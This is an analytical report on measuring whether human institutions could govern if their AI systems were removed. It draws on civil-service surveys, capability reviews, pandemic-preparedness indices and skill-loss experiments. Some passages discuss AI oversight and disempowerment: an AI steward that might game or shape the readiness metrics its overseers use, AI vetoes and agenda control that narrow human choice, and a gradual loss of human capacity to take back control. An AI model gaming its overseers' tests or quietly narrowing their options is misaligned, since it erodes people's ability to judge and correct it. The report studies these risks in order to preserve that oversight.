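# Measuring Whether Human Institutions Could Govern Without AI

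## What is being measured, and why it matters

Unaided capacity is what an institution, such as a tax office, court or parliament, can do once its AI systems are gone, and how well it can do it. For most of the history of computing, nobody had much reason to measure it, because software kept records and did sums while officials decided things. Governments now give AI a growing share of ordinary office work, and some writers on advanced AI have begun to discuss a much larger step, in which people would entrust much of governing to a highly capable AI but keep the right to take it back. That right would be of little use if institutions lacked the unaided capacity to govern, and there is no accepted measure of that capacity.

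### How much government already uses AI

In autumn 2025, British civil servants answered questions about AI for the first time in their annual staff survey. In the median of 102 organisations, 27 percent said that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, according to the official *Civil Service People Survey 2025* results (2026). This median isn't quite the share of all 343,961 people who replied. The figure was 57 percent in the science and technology department, but 22 percent in both the tax authority and the benefits department, which deal with most of the public. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, found the lowest score, 6.5 percent, at the Scottish courts service. In the median organisation, 76 percent thought AI was likely to change their job within five years.

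US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of 105 percent, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from a higher 2024 total and puts the increase at 69 percent. Agencies report these uses themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include, so neither rate deserves much weight. The breakdown is more useful. Where agencies gave a stage, nearly 60 percent of uses were pilots or had not yet started. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action. At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, 17 uses, about half its list, supported service delivery and benefits processing.

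Some officials already doubt that people can keep checking AI's results. In autumn 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. His reason was that cuts had left the department without enough staff to do the checking, not that the AI had become too good to need it. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and would let them run alone only on networks that the agency had analysed and secured.

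All of this concerns adoption, which is different from dependence. An institution depends on AI to the extent that it could not cope without it, and heavy use does not show that. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, gives the example of programmers who write all their code with AI. They may have lost control of something important, or they may just have a good tool, and the usage figure is the same either way. The post suggests adding interviews and sending human reviewers cases they should reject, to see whether they approve them anyway.

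The official figures can overstate or understate dependence on AI. An hour per person is less than 3 percent of a full working week, and a department that lost it would barely notice. But a single inventory entry can represent complete dependence. The US Energy Department uses a commercial AI tool to report incidents around its nuclear sites, and its inventory describes the tool as working "in place of a large team", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. If the department never assembled that team, it has no earlier way of working to return to.

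### The argument about renewal

In this report, an AI steward is a highly capable AI that people have entrusted with governing, or with much of the work of governing, under a mandate they can end. Renewal is the decision, at a fixed date, whether to continue that mandate. No such steward exists. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the closest equivalent in the scholarly literature, setting out conditions for what it calls bounded superintelligent authority. The system would be far more capable than any human institution across much of governing. A constitution would confine it to a specified domain and leave everything else to national and local bodies. Human institutions could constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its authority would lapse unless they periodically reauthorised it. Rost aims to evaluate the arrangement and doesn't recommend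 it. Others favour handing over large decisions. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that philosophically reflective AIs would be more likely than people to get important moral questions right.

The case for measuring unaided capacity rests on three premises.

1. A right to refuse renewal is usable only if people could bear what follows a refusal.
2. Whether they could bear it depends on the unaided capacity of the institutions that would take over.
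3. That capacity can vanish while the offices, the laws and the right itself all remain.

If all three hold, we can tell whether the right to refuse is real only by looking at what the institutions can do, not by reading a constitution.

Political philosophers have had a version of the first dispute, over whether members of a religious or cultural group are free as long as they may leave it. Chandran Kukathas defended a formal right of exit. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the right must be realistic, because permission to leave does little for a woman with no education and nowhere to go. Rost applies the same idea in his test for a governing AI. Identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override the AI, and they must have the abilities needed to use that power.

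The second premise matters because a vote constrains the steward less when the alternative is weaker. Suppose government by the steward is worth 90 points to voters and government by human institutions is worth 70. Voters would then reject a steward whose performance fell below 70. But if the human institutions deteriorated over twenty years until they could manage only 30, the steward's performance could fall to 31 and it would still win every vote without fraud or coercion.

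A large majority for renewal might mean that people like the steward and could manage without it, or that they have no choice, and the vote itself would not show which. For individuals, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) treats delegation as rational if someone prefers AI help and either keeps the ability to do the task or recognises what they have given up. The paper calls it preference inversion when someone prefers the help, can no longer do the task to the required level and denies the loss, and an electorate in that state would report that it was satisfied.

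Human institutions also provide a standard of comparison. Under the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, people may follow an authority whose reasoning they can't reconstruct, as long as they can judge its record. Rost observes that judging a record requires a credible idea of what would have happened otherwise. Working human institutions provide that idea, and if they decay, people can only guess.

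The second premise is the easiest to attack. People who refuse one AI steward could appoint another instead of going back to unaided officials, and Rost's own conditions include replacement. The capacity to govern without AI is therefore less urgent wherever independent rivals exist. But another AI does not help people who have lost confidence in AI government altogether, or who suspect that the rivals share the fault that made them refuse. Somebody would also have to govern during the changeover.

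Most recent discussion of the third premise has taken place on forums where AI researchers debate "handoff", meaning the transfer of important decisions to AIs. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes two kinds. In a trust-handoff, the AIs could do people great harm if they chose, and people rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, the AIs make the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs them. His analogy is a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would study the vizier. One commenter objected that these ideas are too vague to test, since a company's owners also "trust" employees who could wreck the firm together. The objection is weaker against decision-handoff than against trust-handoff, because an observer can at least check whose views predict the outcome.

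In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, Nardo (2026) asked whether AIs might give back decisions that people had handed to them. The AIs might conclude that the transfer had been a mistake, or finish a limited task such as ending a period of acute danger. They might also find that going further would require them to become so capable that they could no longer vouch for their own trustworthiness. Nardo thought this return likely enough that people should not dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime.

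A commenter replied that keeping the institutions in place would not be enough. In Nardo's picture, people stay busy as advisers who answer the AIs' questions and review their proposals. The commenter argued that reviewing someone else's solution does not exercise the ability to produce one, put the steps in order and carry the decision through under pressure. People judge difficult work well because they once did such work. Delegation also tends to start with the highest-stakes decisions, which were the ones that trained that judgement. The loss is hard to see because a reviewer can go on sounding competent for years. If the AIs do well, nothing forces anyone to notice it, and paying to maintain human skill looks increasingly wasteful.

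The commenter describes a mechanism but offers no data. Measuring how fast skills fade would take experiments on people who lose their AI tools. But the third premise requires only that such a loss be possible, and the commenter describes a believable way it could happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a compatible view from the study of catastrophic risk. They argue that delegation by itself does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent when people no longer have a realistic way to regain control, which could happen even amid prosperity. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, accordingly want organisations to benchmark whether they could restore human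 decision-making.

### Four things to fix first

We can't say whether a government could manage without AI until we specify which functions count as governing, what standard they must meet and for how long, and exactly what the government would lose. A hypothetical benefits ministry shows how much the answer depends on each of these choices.

The ministry pays existing claimants, decides new claims, hears appeals and revises the rules on who qualifies. Ordinary software can pay existing claimants by repeating last month's list, so the ministry can do this without AI and with very few staff. New claims need caseworkers. Appeals need people who can read a file and say where a decision went wrong, and new rules need people who can foresee what a change will do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which deals with Australian law, names legislative, executive and judicial functions as the core of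 government and raises the question of whether a constitution permits delegating them to autonomous systems at all. The ministry does a little of each. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) provides a finer rule, defining "governable dependence" as dependence that people can observe and that preserves whatever human abilities a role still needs. Someone who must contest, supervise or answer for a decision needs abilities that a data-entry clerk does not. Under that rule, the ministry could lose typing skills but would have to preserve the skills of its appeals officers.

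Suppose the ministry receives 40,000 claims each week, counting only new ones. With AI, it decides each claim within two days, and 1,000 caseworkers check the results. Without AI, those 1,000 caseworkers could each decide 20 claims a week, so the ministry would decide 20,000 and the queue would grow by 20,000 every week. Before it had AI, the ministry employed 2,500 caseworkers, and claimants waited three weeks. Ministers judge that people could tolerate a wait of at most six weeks.

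| What goes, and for how long | Longest wait | As good as with AI (two days) | As good as before AI (three weeks) | Tolerable (six weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's model, until a rival's takes over after two weeks | 1 week | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| All the ministry's AI, for eight weeks | 4 weeks | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| All the ministry's AI, for six months | 13 weeks | Fail | Fail | Fail |
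| The steward alone, for good | 2 days | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Someone who claims four weeks into an eight-week removal of the AI waits four weeks, because the staff need that long to process the 80,000 people ahead. Later claimants wait less, assuming the AI clears the backlog as soon as it returns. The staff and their skills are the same in every row.

Of the three standards, "as good as with AI" is close to useless as a test. Agencies adopt AI because it improves on what they had, so nearly every institution will fail, and by more each year as the AI improves, even if no official gets worse at the job. "As good as before AI" can at least be checked against records, though the old ministry may have been a poor one. The third standard, "tolerable", depends on a political judgement about how long people can go without money. The argument about renewal requires only tolerable performance,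 but voters gain leverage from every improvement above that level.

A longer removal is not always harder. Suppose the ministry loses its AI permanently and takes nine months to hire and train 1,500 more caseworkers. By then 780,000 people are waiting. The full staff can decide 50,000 claims a week, so the queue shrinks by 10,000 a week and disappears after another year and a half. From then on, the ministry does as well as it did before AI. It failed the six-month test badly, yet it can do this part of its work without AI indefinitely. Refusing renewal would be more like this case than a sudden outage, since the date is known in advance and hiring could start early.

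The bottom row shows how much the result depends on which AI is removed. The ministry passes on every standard because its caseworkers keep their ordinary tools. If the steward had also set the benefit rates and rewritten the rules whenever unemployment changed, claims would still be decided in two days, but nobody at the ministry would know how to revise the rules. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed AI uses for which US agencies gave details, so losing one supplier is a much more ordinary event. It tests how quickly the ministry can switch suppliers but reveals little about its staff. Removing "all AI" is harder to define than it sounds, because claimants may keep their own systems. If they use them to write appeals, the ministry will face more appeals than it did before either side had AI.

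These four points have to be settled before the test, because whoever settles them afterward can choose the verdict. Even then, a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people aim at it (Goodhart's law), and people can game readiness tests in many ways. The steward might game them too. Rost warns that a system so much more capable than its overseers could anticipate and shape the metrics they use to judge it.

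### When the task itself has changed

In the example so far, only the workers change, but the work may change too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI systems come to draft and interpret legislation, the law could grow too complex for people to follow without AI. Officials might still review the AI's decisions, but their review could rely on more AI.

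In the ministry, the steward might replace a dozen flat rates with a payment calculated separately for each household and adjusted every week. Claimants might be better off, but neither a caseworker with all the skills of 2020 nor the ministry's best lawyer could work out a single payment. The ministry's capacity to do the work unaided would have collapsed even though no one had forgotten anything. That capacity depends on the difficulty of the task as much as on the people, so bringing back the old staff and manuals would not restore it.

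The difficulty grows when systems are connected. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex technology. When parts are tightly coupled with little slack, people may struggle to understand an error, let alone correct it in time. If the weekly payments depend on live tax and rent data, officials who take over one ministry will also have to deal with faults from two others.

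How much of this will happen is conjecture. A government that took over from a steward could also simplify, an option the gloomier accounts tend to omit. It could return to flat rates within a few months and accept that some households would be worse off. A fair test would therefore let officials govern more crudely than the steward did and measure whether the public could tolerate the result. A test in which officials ran last decade's system with last decade's caseload would overstate their ability.

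### The comparison with electricity

A ministry plainly couldn't run for long without electricity, so nobody asks whether it could, and no one thinks the public is less free as a result. If AI is one more utility, testing government without it looks like nostalgia, and the money would do more good spent on reliable supply. Officials have started to talk this way. FedScoop reported that Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, called AI "more like a utility than a capital investment", though she was discussing how agencies should buy it.

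Much of the present use of AI is like the use of a utility such as electricity. If a tool that transcribes meetings fails, the sensible remedy is a second supplier. Hospitals likewise prepare for power cuts by keeping and testing generators, rather than by training surgeons to operate without electric light.

The comparison with electricity fails for a steward, because electricity does not make decisions or hold a mandate. The current that lights a benefits office does not affect who qualifies for a benefit, and the grid has no authority for voters to renew. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that earlier technology either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum is needed, and AI can increasingly do that part as well. A backup generator fully solves a power cut because people only wanted power.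 Voters who refuse to renew a steward want someone else to decide, and a backup of the same steward does not give them that.

Most of what governments are now buying falls between the transcription tool and the steward, including systems that recommend who gets a benefit while an official signs the decision. For these systems, the comparison with electricity gets weaker as the official's own judgement does, because using electricity doesn't require anyone to notice when a recommendation is wrong. Kevin Walsh, who leads IT and cybersecurity work at the US Government Accountability Office, told the same meeting that agencies need "the expertise and the capability to say, ‘that’s not right.’"

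## Written assessments and capability indices

The usual way to find out whether an agency has the expertise it needs is to send in assessors. They read plans, budgets and staffing records, interview managers, and score the agency on each item in a list of what a capable organisation should have. The method is fairly cheap, hardly interrupts anyone's work, and can cover a whole government in a year or two.

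A written assessment is better at finding incapacity than capacity. If a benefits ministry employs nobody who has ever decided a claim without AI, the assessor can conclude that it lacks the capacity to do so. If it employs 1,000 such people, the assessor still doesn't know how many claims they would decide in a week, or how many they would get wrong. The best evidence on how far to trust a good score comes from assessments that had nothing to do with AI.

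### Scoring government departments

From 2006 to 2012 the British government ran Capability Reviews of its departments. In the first round, a team of five people from outside each department, typically including two from business and one from local government, scored it on ten elements of leadership, strategy and delivery. The National Audit Office's *Assessment of the Capability Review programme* (2009) converts the verdicts to a scale from 0 ("serious concerns") to 4 ("strong"). The round covered 17 departments and cost £324,000 per department. Two-thirds of the scores were below 3 ("well placed").

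The auditors then compared each department's average score for delivery with the share of its official performance targets that it had met or was on track to meet. The correlation was −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The Home Office received the lowest overall score of any department while it was on track to meet its targets. The Department for International Development scored well on delivery but was on track for one target out of six.

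The scores may still have value, because the targets were a poor test of them. The development department's targets included global poverty and HIV infection rates in Africa. The department fully controlled only one of its six targets, and it met that one. There were also at most 17 departments, so a true correlation of 0.4 could have come out near zero by chance. Still, nobody could point to a link. A committee of the UK Parliament (2009) attributed this to the largely qualitative and subjective evidence behind the scores.

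The reviewers also concentrated on senior leaders. They did not directly assess middle managers or front-line staff, and they only indirectly covered the roughly 270 agencies and public bodies that deliver many of the services. This is the wrong focus for judging unaided capacity, because a ministry that lost its AI would need people who could decide claims before it needed a competent board.

In the first six departments that reviewers visited again, the number of elements in the "urgent development area" category fell from 14 to 1. The auditors accepted this as evidence of better capability but found no clear effect on what the public received. For the last round, departments assessed themselves, which Willis (2012) noted they were not inclined to do in public. The Institute for Government added up the scores and found that the total had risen only from 505 to 509, but the Ministry of Justice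 and the tax authority had moved from the bottom two places into the top four. Both may have improved greatly in three years, or they may have rated themselves more generously than outside reviewers had. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and neither requires anyone to have gamed them deliberately.

Indices of state capacity extend the method to whole countries. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine surveys of firms and households with ratings by outside experts. V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, asks several experts about each country, including how far its officials follow the law, and adjusts statistically for strict and lenient raters. Agreement among the experts is only partial evidence that their ratings are accurate, since they read the same news and all know which countries are rich. AI adds another problem, because anyone who rates a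 tax office in 2026 is rating its staff and its AI together. If AI makes the office faster while the staff lose their skills, the rating will rise even though the office has become less able to work without AI.

### Health-security scores and COVID-19

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It ranked 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics, using 140 questions. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the United States came first with 83.5. The World Health Organization (WHO) already supported a similar exercise, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which a country volunteers for a review of 19 technical areas and outsiders check the result. Within months of the index's publication, nearly every country covered by either exercise had to respond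 to COVID-19.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their COVID-19 deaths up to July 2020. Countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths per million, not fewer as expected, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. The two sets of scores correlated with each other at 0.82, so the assessors largely agreed about which countries were ready and, on this evidence, were mistaken. The scores also did little to predict how fast a country would find its first case, which air travel from China predicted far better.

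One of several replies from defenders of the indices is that rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations, and COVID-19 killed mostly old people. In Haider and colleagues' model, each extra percentage point of population aged 65 or over was associated with 10 percent more deaths, and neither index was a significant predictor. Adjusting for age therefore removes the association between higher scores and more deaths, but it doesn't show that higher scores predicted fewer deaths.

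Countries with better laboratories record more of their COVID-19 deaths, which can distort comparisons between countries. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examines first-wave deaths that official counts missed, and attributes most of them to the virus itself rather than to overloaded hospitals. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares death rates 300 days after each country's first case, holding national income constant. In the official data, a 10 percent higher GHS score was associated with 3 percent more deaths. When estimated unreported deaths were included, it was associated with 7 percent fewer. Adjusting for age as well made this about 10 percent fewer, though the margin of error for that estimate just reached zero.

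Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made both corrections in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Their analysis covered 183 countries, according to PHCC, a New Zealand public-health research centre. The GHS Index team reports that the vast majority of countries with strong capacities had lower mortality than less prepared ones. This finding is the main defence of the index. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, so independent confirmation matters more than usual.

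Independent work only partly confirms this finding. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and also corrected for unreported deaths and age. They found no meaningful association between any preparedness index and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. One difference is that they also adjusted for national income and several health conditions, such as body weight. That adjustment hides some of the benefit of preparedness if preparedness works partly through wealth, but a fair test needs it if the scores mainly reflect wealth.

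The most recent evidence favours the view that the scores mainly reflect wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across the full sample, countries with higher GHS scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the study separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the relationship weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. The two groups were small, so the analysis could have missed a modest real effect. But the study used the 2021 edition of the index, whose scorers were working during the pandemic, and that should have made excess mortality easier to predict.

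The result of such a test also depends on its date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between scores and deaths in major EU countries and the UK was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The scores had not changed, but higher scores went with more deaths at first and with fewer later, so someone who rejected the index after six months might have endorsed it a year later.

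The scores track outcomes better for familiar diseases. Using pre-pandemic data, PHCC's researchers found that the proportion of deaths due to communicable disease fell by 4.8 percent for each 10-point rise in the GHS Index. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that, across 91 countries, higher JEE scores went with fewer deaths from known communicable diseases, even after adjusting for wealth and access to health care, but not with fewer deaths from COVID-19. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, a study of 96 countries, reached a similar result. Assessors know what a good measles programme looks like because they have seen many measles outbreaks, but none has seen a modern ministry lose all its AI for six months. A score for coping with that loss therefore deserves about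 as much trust as a pandemic score did in 2019.

The last defence of the GHS Index is political: an index can record laboratories and emergency plans, but it cannot make a government use them. Later research by the index's own team pointed to sociopolitical and governance variables. Bollyky and colleagues found that infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and, especially, one another. If that link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have cut global infections by 40 percent. This defence excuses the people who scored the laboratories, but it concedes that the index omitted or gave little weight to the things that mattered most in predicting which countries would cope, which was its purpose. An assessor of unaided capacity could make the same mistake by counting trained caseworkers without asking whether a minister would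 call on them or whether claimants would accept their decisions.

### Form without function

Jain and colleagues offer several explanations for the JEE's failure on COVID-19, including the scale of the pandemic and the absence of vaccines. Another, which applies to almost any written assessment, is that evaluators mostly record whether policies, procedures and systems exist, because their quality is harder to demonstrate.

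*Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the form of a capable institution without acquiring its function. The idea comes partly from biology. Predators avoid the harmless scarlet kingsnake because its bands resemble those of the venomous coral snake. A government can likewise keep its donor funding by passing a model procurement law, creating an anti-corruption agency and publishing a strategy. Copying is safer for officials than experimenting, since they are unlikely to lose their jobs for adopting best practice. Mimicry works best where outsiders cannot easily observe whether an institution performs its function.

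Written assessments and capability indices can hardly ever measure an institution's capacity to work without AI, because nobody needs that capacity while the AI is running. A ministry could have a continuity plan, a director responsible for manual operations and a training certificate for every caseworker, and still be unable to decide claims without AI. Its officials may sincerely believe in the plan because they have never had a reason to doubt it.

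One alternative is to measure something an institution does rather than its form. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Alberto Chong and colleagues (2014) posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of five large cities, addressed to businesses that did not exist. An international postal convention obliges countries to return such letters, and each envelope carried a return address in the United States. After a year, 59 percent of the letters had come back, but only 35 percent had done so within 90 days. All ten came back from 21 countries, and none from 16.

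The test measured whether postal services returned letters sent to false addresses, rather than whether they had a good returns policy. The task was the same everywhere, the staff did not know that anyone was watching, and the result was a number that anyone could interpret. But the test was narrow, since a country can return letters promptly and run terrible hospitals. Chong and colleagues also concluded that both technology and management affected the results, so the test does not measure people alone. A letter may come back because a clerk noticed the false address or because a machine did. Finding out what the clerks can do would require testing them without the machine.

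### Finding the dependence on AI

A ministry needs to know where it uses AI before anyone removes it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a method for British financial firms that would transfer easily to government. The firm lists every AI component behind each important service and classifies each component by criticality, meaning how much its failure would harm the service, and substitutability, meaning how easily the service could continue without it. Substitutability has three levels. A component is "substitutable" if another model or supplier could take over, "degradable" if the service could fall back on people or simpler software within an acceptable limit of disruption, and "irreducible" if nothing could replace it.

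The combination determines how much attention each component needs. One of Shelby's examples is a chatbot that answers customers' first questions. It is critical, but it is degradable if the firm still has a contact centre big enough to take the calls, in which case the firm should rehearse the switch. Another is a machine-learning model that watches payments for suspicious activity. If the firm has scrapped the old rules-based software and kept no other method, the model is critical and irreducible, which is the worst combination. A supplier can be a problem even when no single use is. If one company's model runs the chatbot, several office tools and the checks on new customers, they will all fail together.

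Shelby's most useful claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", where a fallback is the planned way of continuing when the AI is lost. Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts it only if the people are on the staff, can still do the work without the AI and practise often enough to stay able. Otherwise, Shelby says, the firm should reclassify the component as irreducible, whatever its register records. An auditor can therefore look for isomorphic mimicry by asking for the names of the people in the fallback, their current duties and the date when each last did the job.

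Two changes would make the method suitable for measuring capacity without AI. First, the register should separate replacement by people from replacement by another AI. A second model may be no help to voters deciding whether to end an AI steward's mandate, even though it would work well for a bank. Second, each classification should state the period it covers. The benefits ministry described earlier could keep waits tolerable without AI for eight weeks but not for six months, so its claims system is degradable over the shorter period and irreducible over the longer one.

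Shelby also warns about AI that fails without stopping. If a model's accuracy drifts, it still produces decisions on time and in the right format, so monitors built to detect outages don't detect the problem. A ministry's register should therefore record how staff would notice bad decisions, as well as what they would do if the decisions stopped.

A register can only list the AI that its compilers know about, and AI often arrives inside a supplier's product or through a team that didn't report it. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for AI use from outside government, by running 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. The estimates for 2021, before chatbots were widespread, were near zero for every source. By 2026, four of the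 ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing, and the estimated share of AI-written text averaged 7 percent across the Chinese sources and 5 percent across the American ones.

The figures varied within each country. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI, had one of the highest, at 13 percent. In the United States the signal was strongest in an army journal and in news releases from the defence research agency, while White House science-policy releases and AI-related entries in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, showed none. Some of these samples were tiny, with only five White House releases for 2026. Detectors can miss text that someone has paraphrased. Pangram has had little independent checking on Chinese, and it helped to pay for the study.

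Such monitoring could still be useful because it can be done without anyone's permission. US defence and intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories of their AI, and auditors have found errors and gaps in the inventories that other agencies do publish. But traces of AI in prose show that officials use it, not that they depend on it, and can miss the most serious kind of dependence. A detector would find nothing if an AI chose the policy and an official wrote every word of the text.

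### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux approach the problem through social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AIs.

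For example, a committee of five officials might change benefit rules by majority vote. Any three of them can pass a proposal, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five. In a second version, a proposal also needs sign-off from an AI that checks its cost. The table adds a third version, in which four officials together can overrule the AI.

| For passing a proposal | Majority of five officials | Majority plus AI sign-off | AI sign-off, which four officials can overrule |
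|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Minimal coalitions | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Size of each minimal coalition | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimal coalitions without the AI | 10 | 0 | 5 |

When the AI's sign-off becomes required, the number of decisive coalitions stays at 16 and the number of minimal ones stays at ten, but the size of a minimal coalition rises from three to four. In an all-human committee, that increase would look like a healthy demand for broader agreement. The AI's veto is visible only in the coalitions' membership, where each official belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions and the AI belongs to all ten. The AI cannot pass a rule change alone, but it can block any change, even one that all five officials support.

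Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions, so it is far from that state, although its members have already lost the power to act independently. A committee of five people who must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, so a low count is alarming only when the members include an AI.

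AI can also gain influence without any vote. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by RAND, where both authors work, Boudreaux calls control of the agenda the subtlest way people lose their say. Suppose the AI has no sign-off but reduces 40 possible rule changes to a shortlist of three. If the assessor counts only votes on the shortlist, the committee matches the first column of the table exactly. Counting over all 40 options would show that no group of officials can choose any of the missing 37. The metric therefore works only if the assessor knows what the AI left out, which even the officials may not know.

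Boudreaux also suggests simpler warning signs, such as how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He gives trends more weight than any single reading, but trends can also mislead. If overrides fall from 10 percent of cases to 1 percent, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have given up.

The deeper limitation is that coalitions describe who is entitled to decide, even if those people lack the ability to do so. In the third column, four officials may overrule the AI whenever they like, but if none of them can estimate what a rule change would cost, they will either never overrule it or do so without knowing the cost. Learning to make those estimates could take years, even though repealing the sign-off rule might take only an afternoon.

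This is why Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation to benchmark whether human decision-making could be restored matters more here than their three metrics. They think restoring it would require preserving human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together. To make that a benchmark for the committee, an assessor would have to run a test with a set task and deadline, rather than assess documents. For example, the five officials might have a month to design and cost a real rule change without AI, and independent analysts could then check their figures.

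### What to write down about one ministry

A written assessment of the benefits ministry should have at least seven entries. Documents and interviews can settle part of almost every one.

| Entry | What documents and interviews can settle | What only a live test can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Services that must continue, the minimum standard, and which AI goes for how long | All of it, since these are decisions | Nothing |
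| Every AI system behind each service | The systems that staff and suppliers know about | Whether the list is complete |
| What would replace each system: another AI, simpler software or people | Contracts, licences, assigned staff | Whether the replacement can handle the workload |
| Caseworkers who could decide claims unaided | Their number, and when each last did so | How many claims they decide a week, and how accurately |
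| Rules and records that people can use directly | Whether manuals are current and files readable | Whether a caseworker can get from a file to the right payment |
| Who may remove the AI, and who decides afterwards | Legal powers and voting rules | Whether those people would act in time, and competently |
| Time needed to rebuild the workforce | Past speed of hiring and training | Whether recruits reach the standard by the forecast date |

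Wherever the last column has an entry, the assessor should write down a number that a test could contradict, such as "Each caseworker can decide 20 claims a week without AI." No test could contradict "Robust manual fallback in place." The ministry's result depends on how many claims each caseworker can decide, which its staffing records would not show. At 20 claims a week, nobody waits more than four weeks during an eight-week removal of the AI. At 10, the longest wait is six weeks, which is just tolerable. At 8, it is nearly six and a half weeks, and the ministry fails.

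## Testing officials without their AI tools

To check a statement such as "Each caseworker can decide 20 claims a week without AI", the benefits ministry can take the AI away from some caseworkers, give them claims and count how many they decide correctly. The count measures their present ability but doesn't show whether AI made them worse, because a caseworker who manages 12 claims may never have been able to manage more.

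*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes "tool-removal cost" from "epistemic transfer". Tool-removal cost is the gap between how people perform with the AI and how similar people perform without it. Epistemic transfer is the difference in later unaided performance between people who practised with AI and people who spent the time some other way. In the ministry, a caseworker decides 40 claims a week with AI and 20 without, so the tool-removal cost is 20 claims a week. If similar caseworkers who never had the AI also decide 20, using it has not harmed anyone's skills.

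A vote on renewal depends mainly on how well officials perform without AI, whatever the cause. But a ministry trying to predict whether they will perform as well for another ten years also needs to know how using AI affects their skills. Nearly all the experiments address this second question.

### What people can do after the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments on American adults recruited online. In the reading experiment, everyone first answered one easy comprehension question unaided. One group then answered five questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and a control group answered the same five without it. The researchers then removed the AI and asked everyone three more questions. In the final sample of 168 people, the group that had been offered GPT-5, whether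 or not they had used it, answered 76 percent of these correctly, compared with 89 percent for the control group.

In two experiments with fractions, people solved a smaller share of problems after using AI than a control group did. In the first, with 305 people, the rates were 57 and 74 percent. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying, so more weak performers probably stayed in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 585 people and used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, they found a smaller and more believable gap, with rates of 71 and 77 percent.

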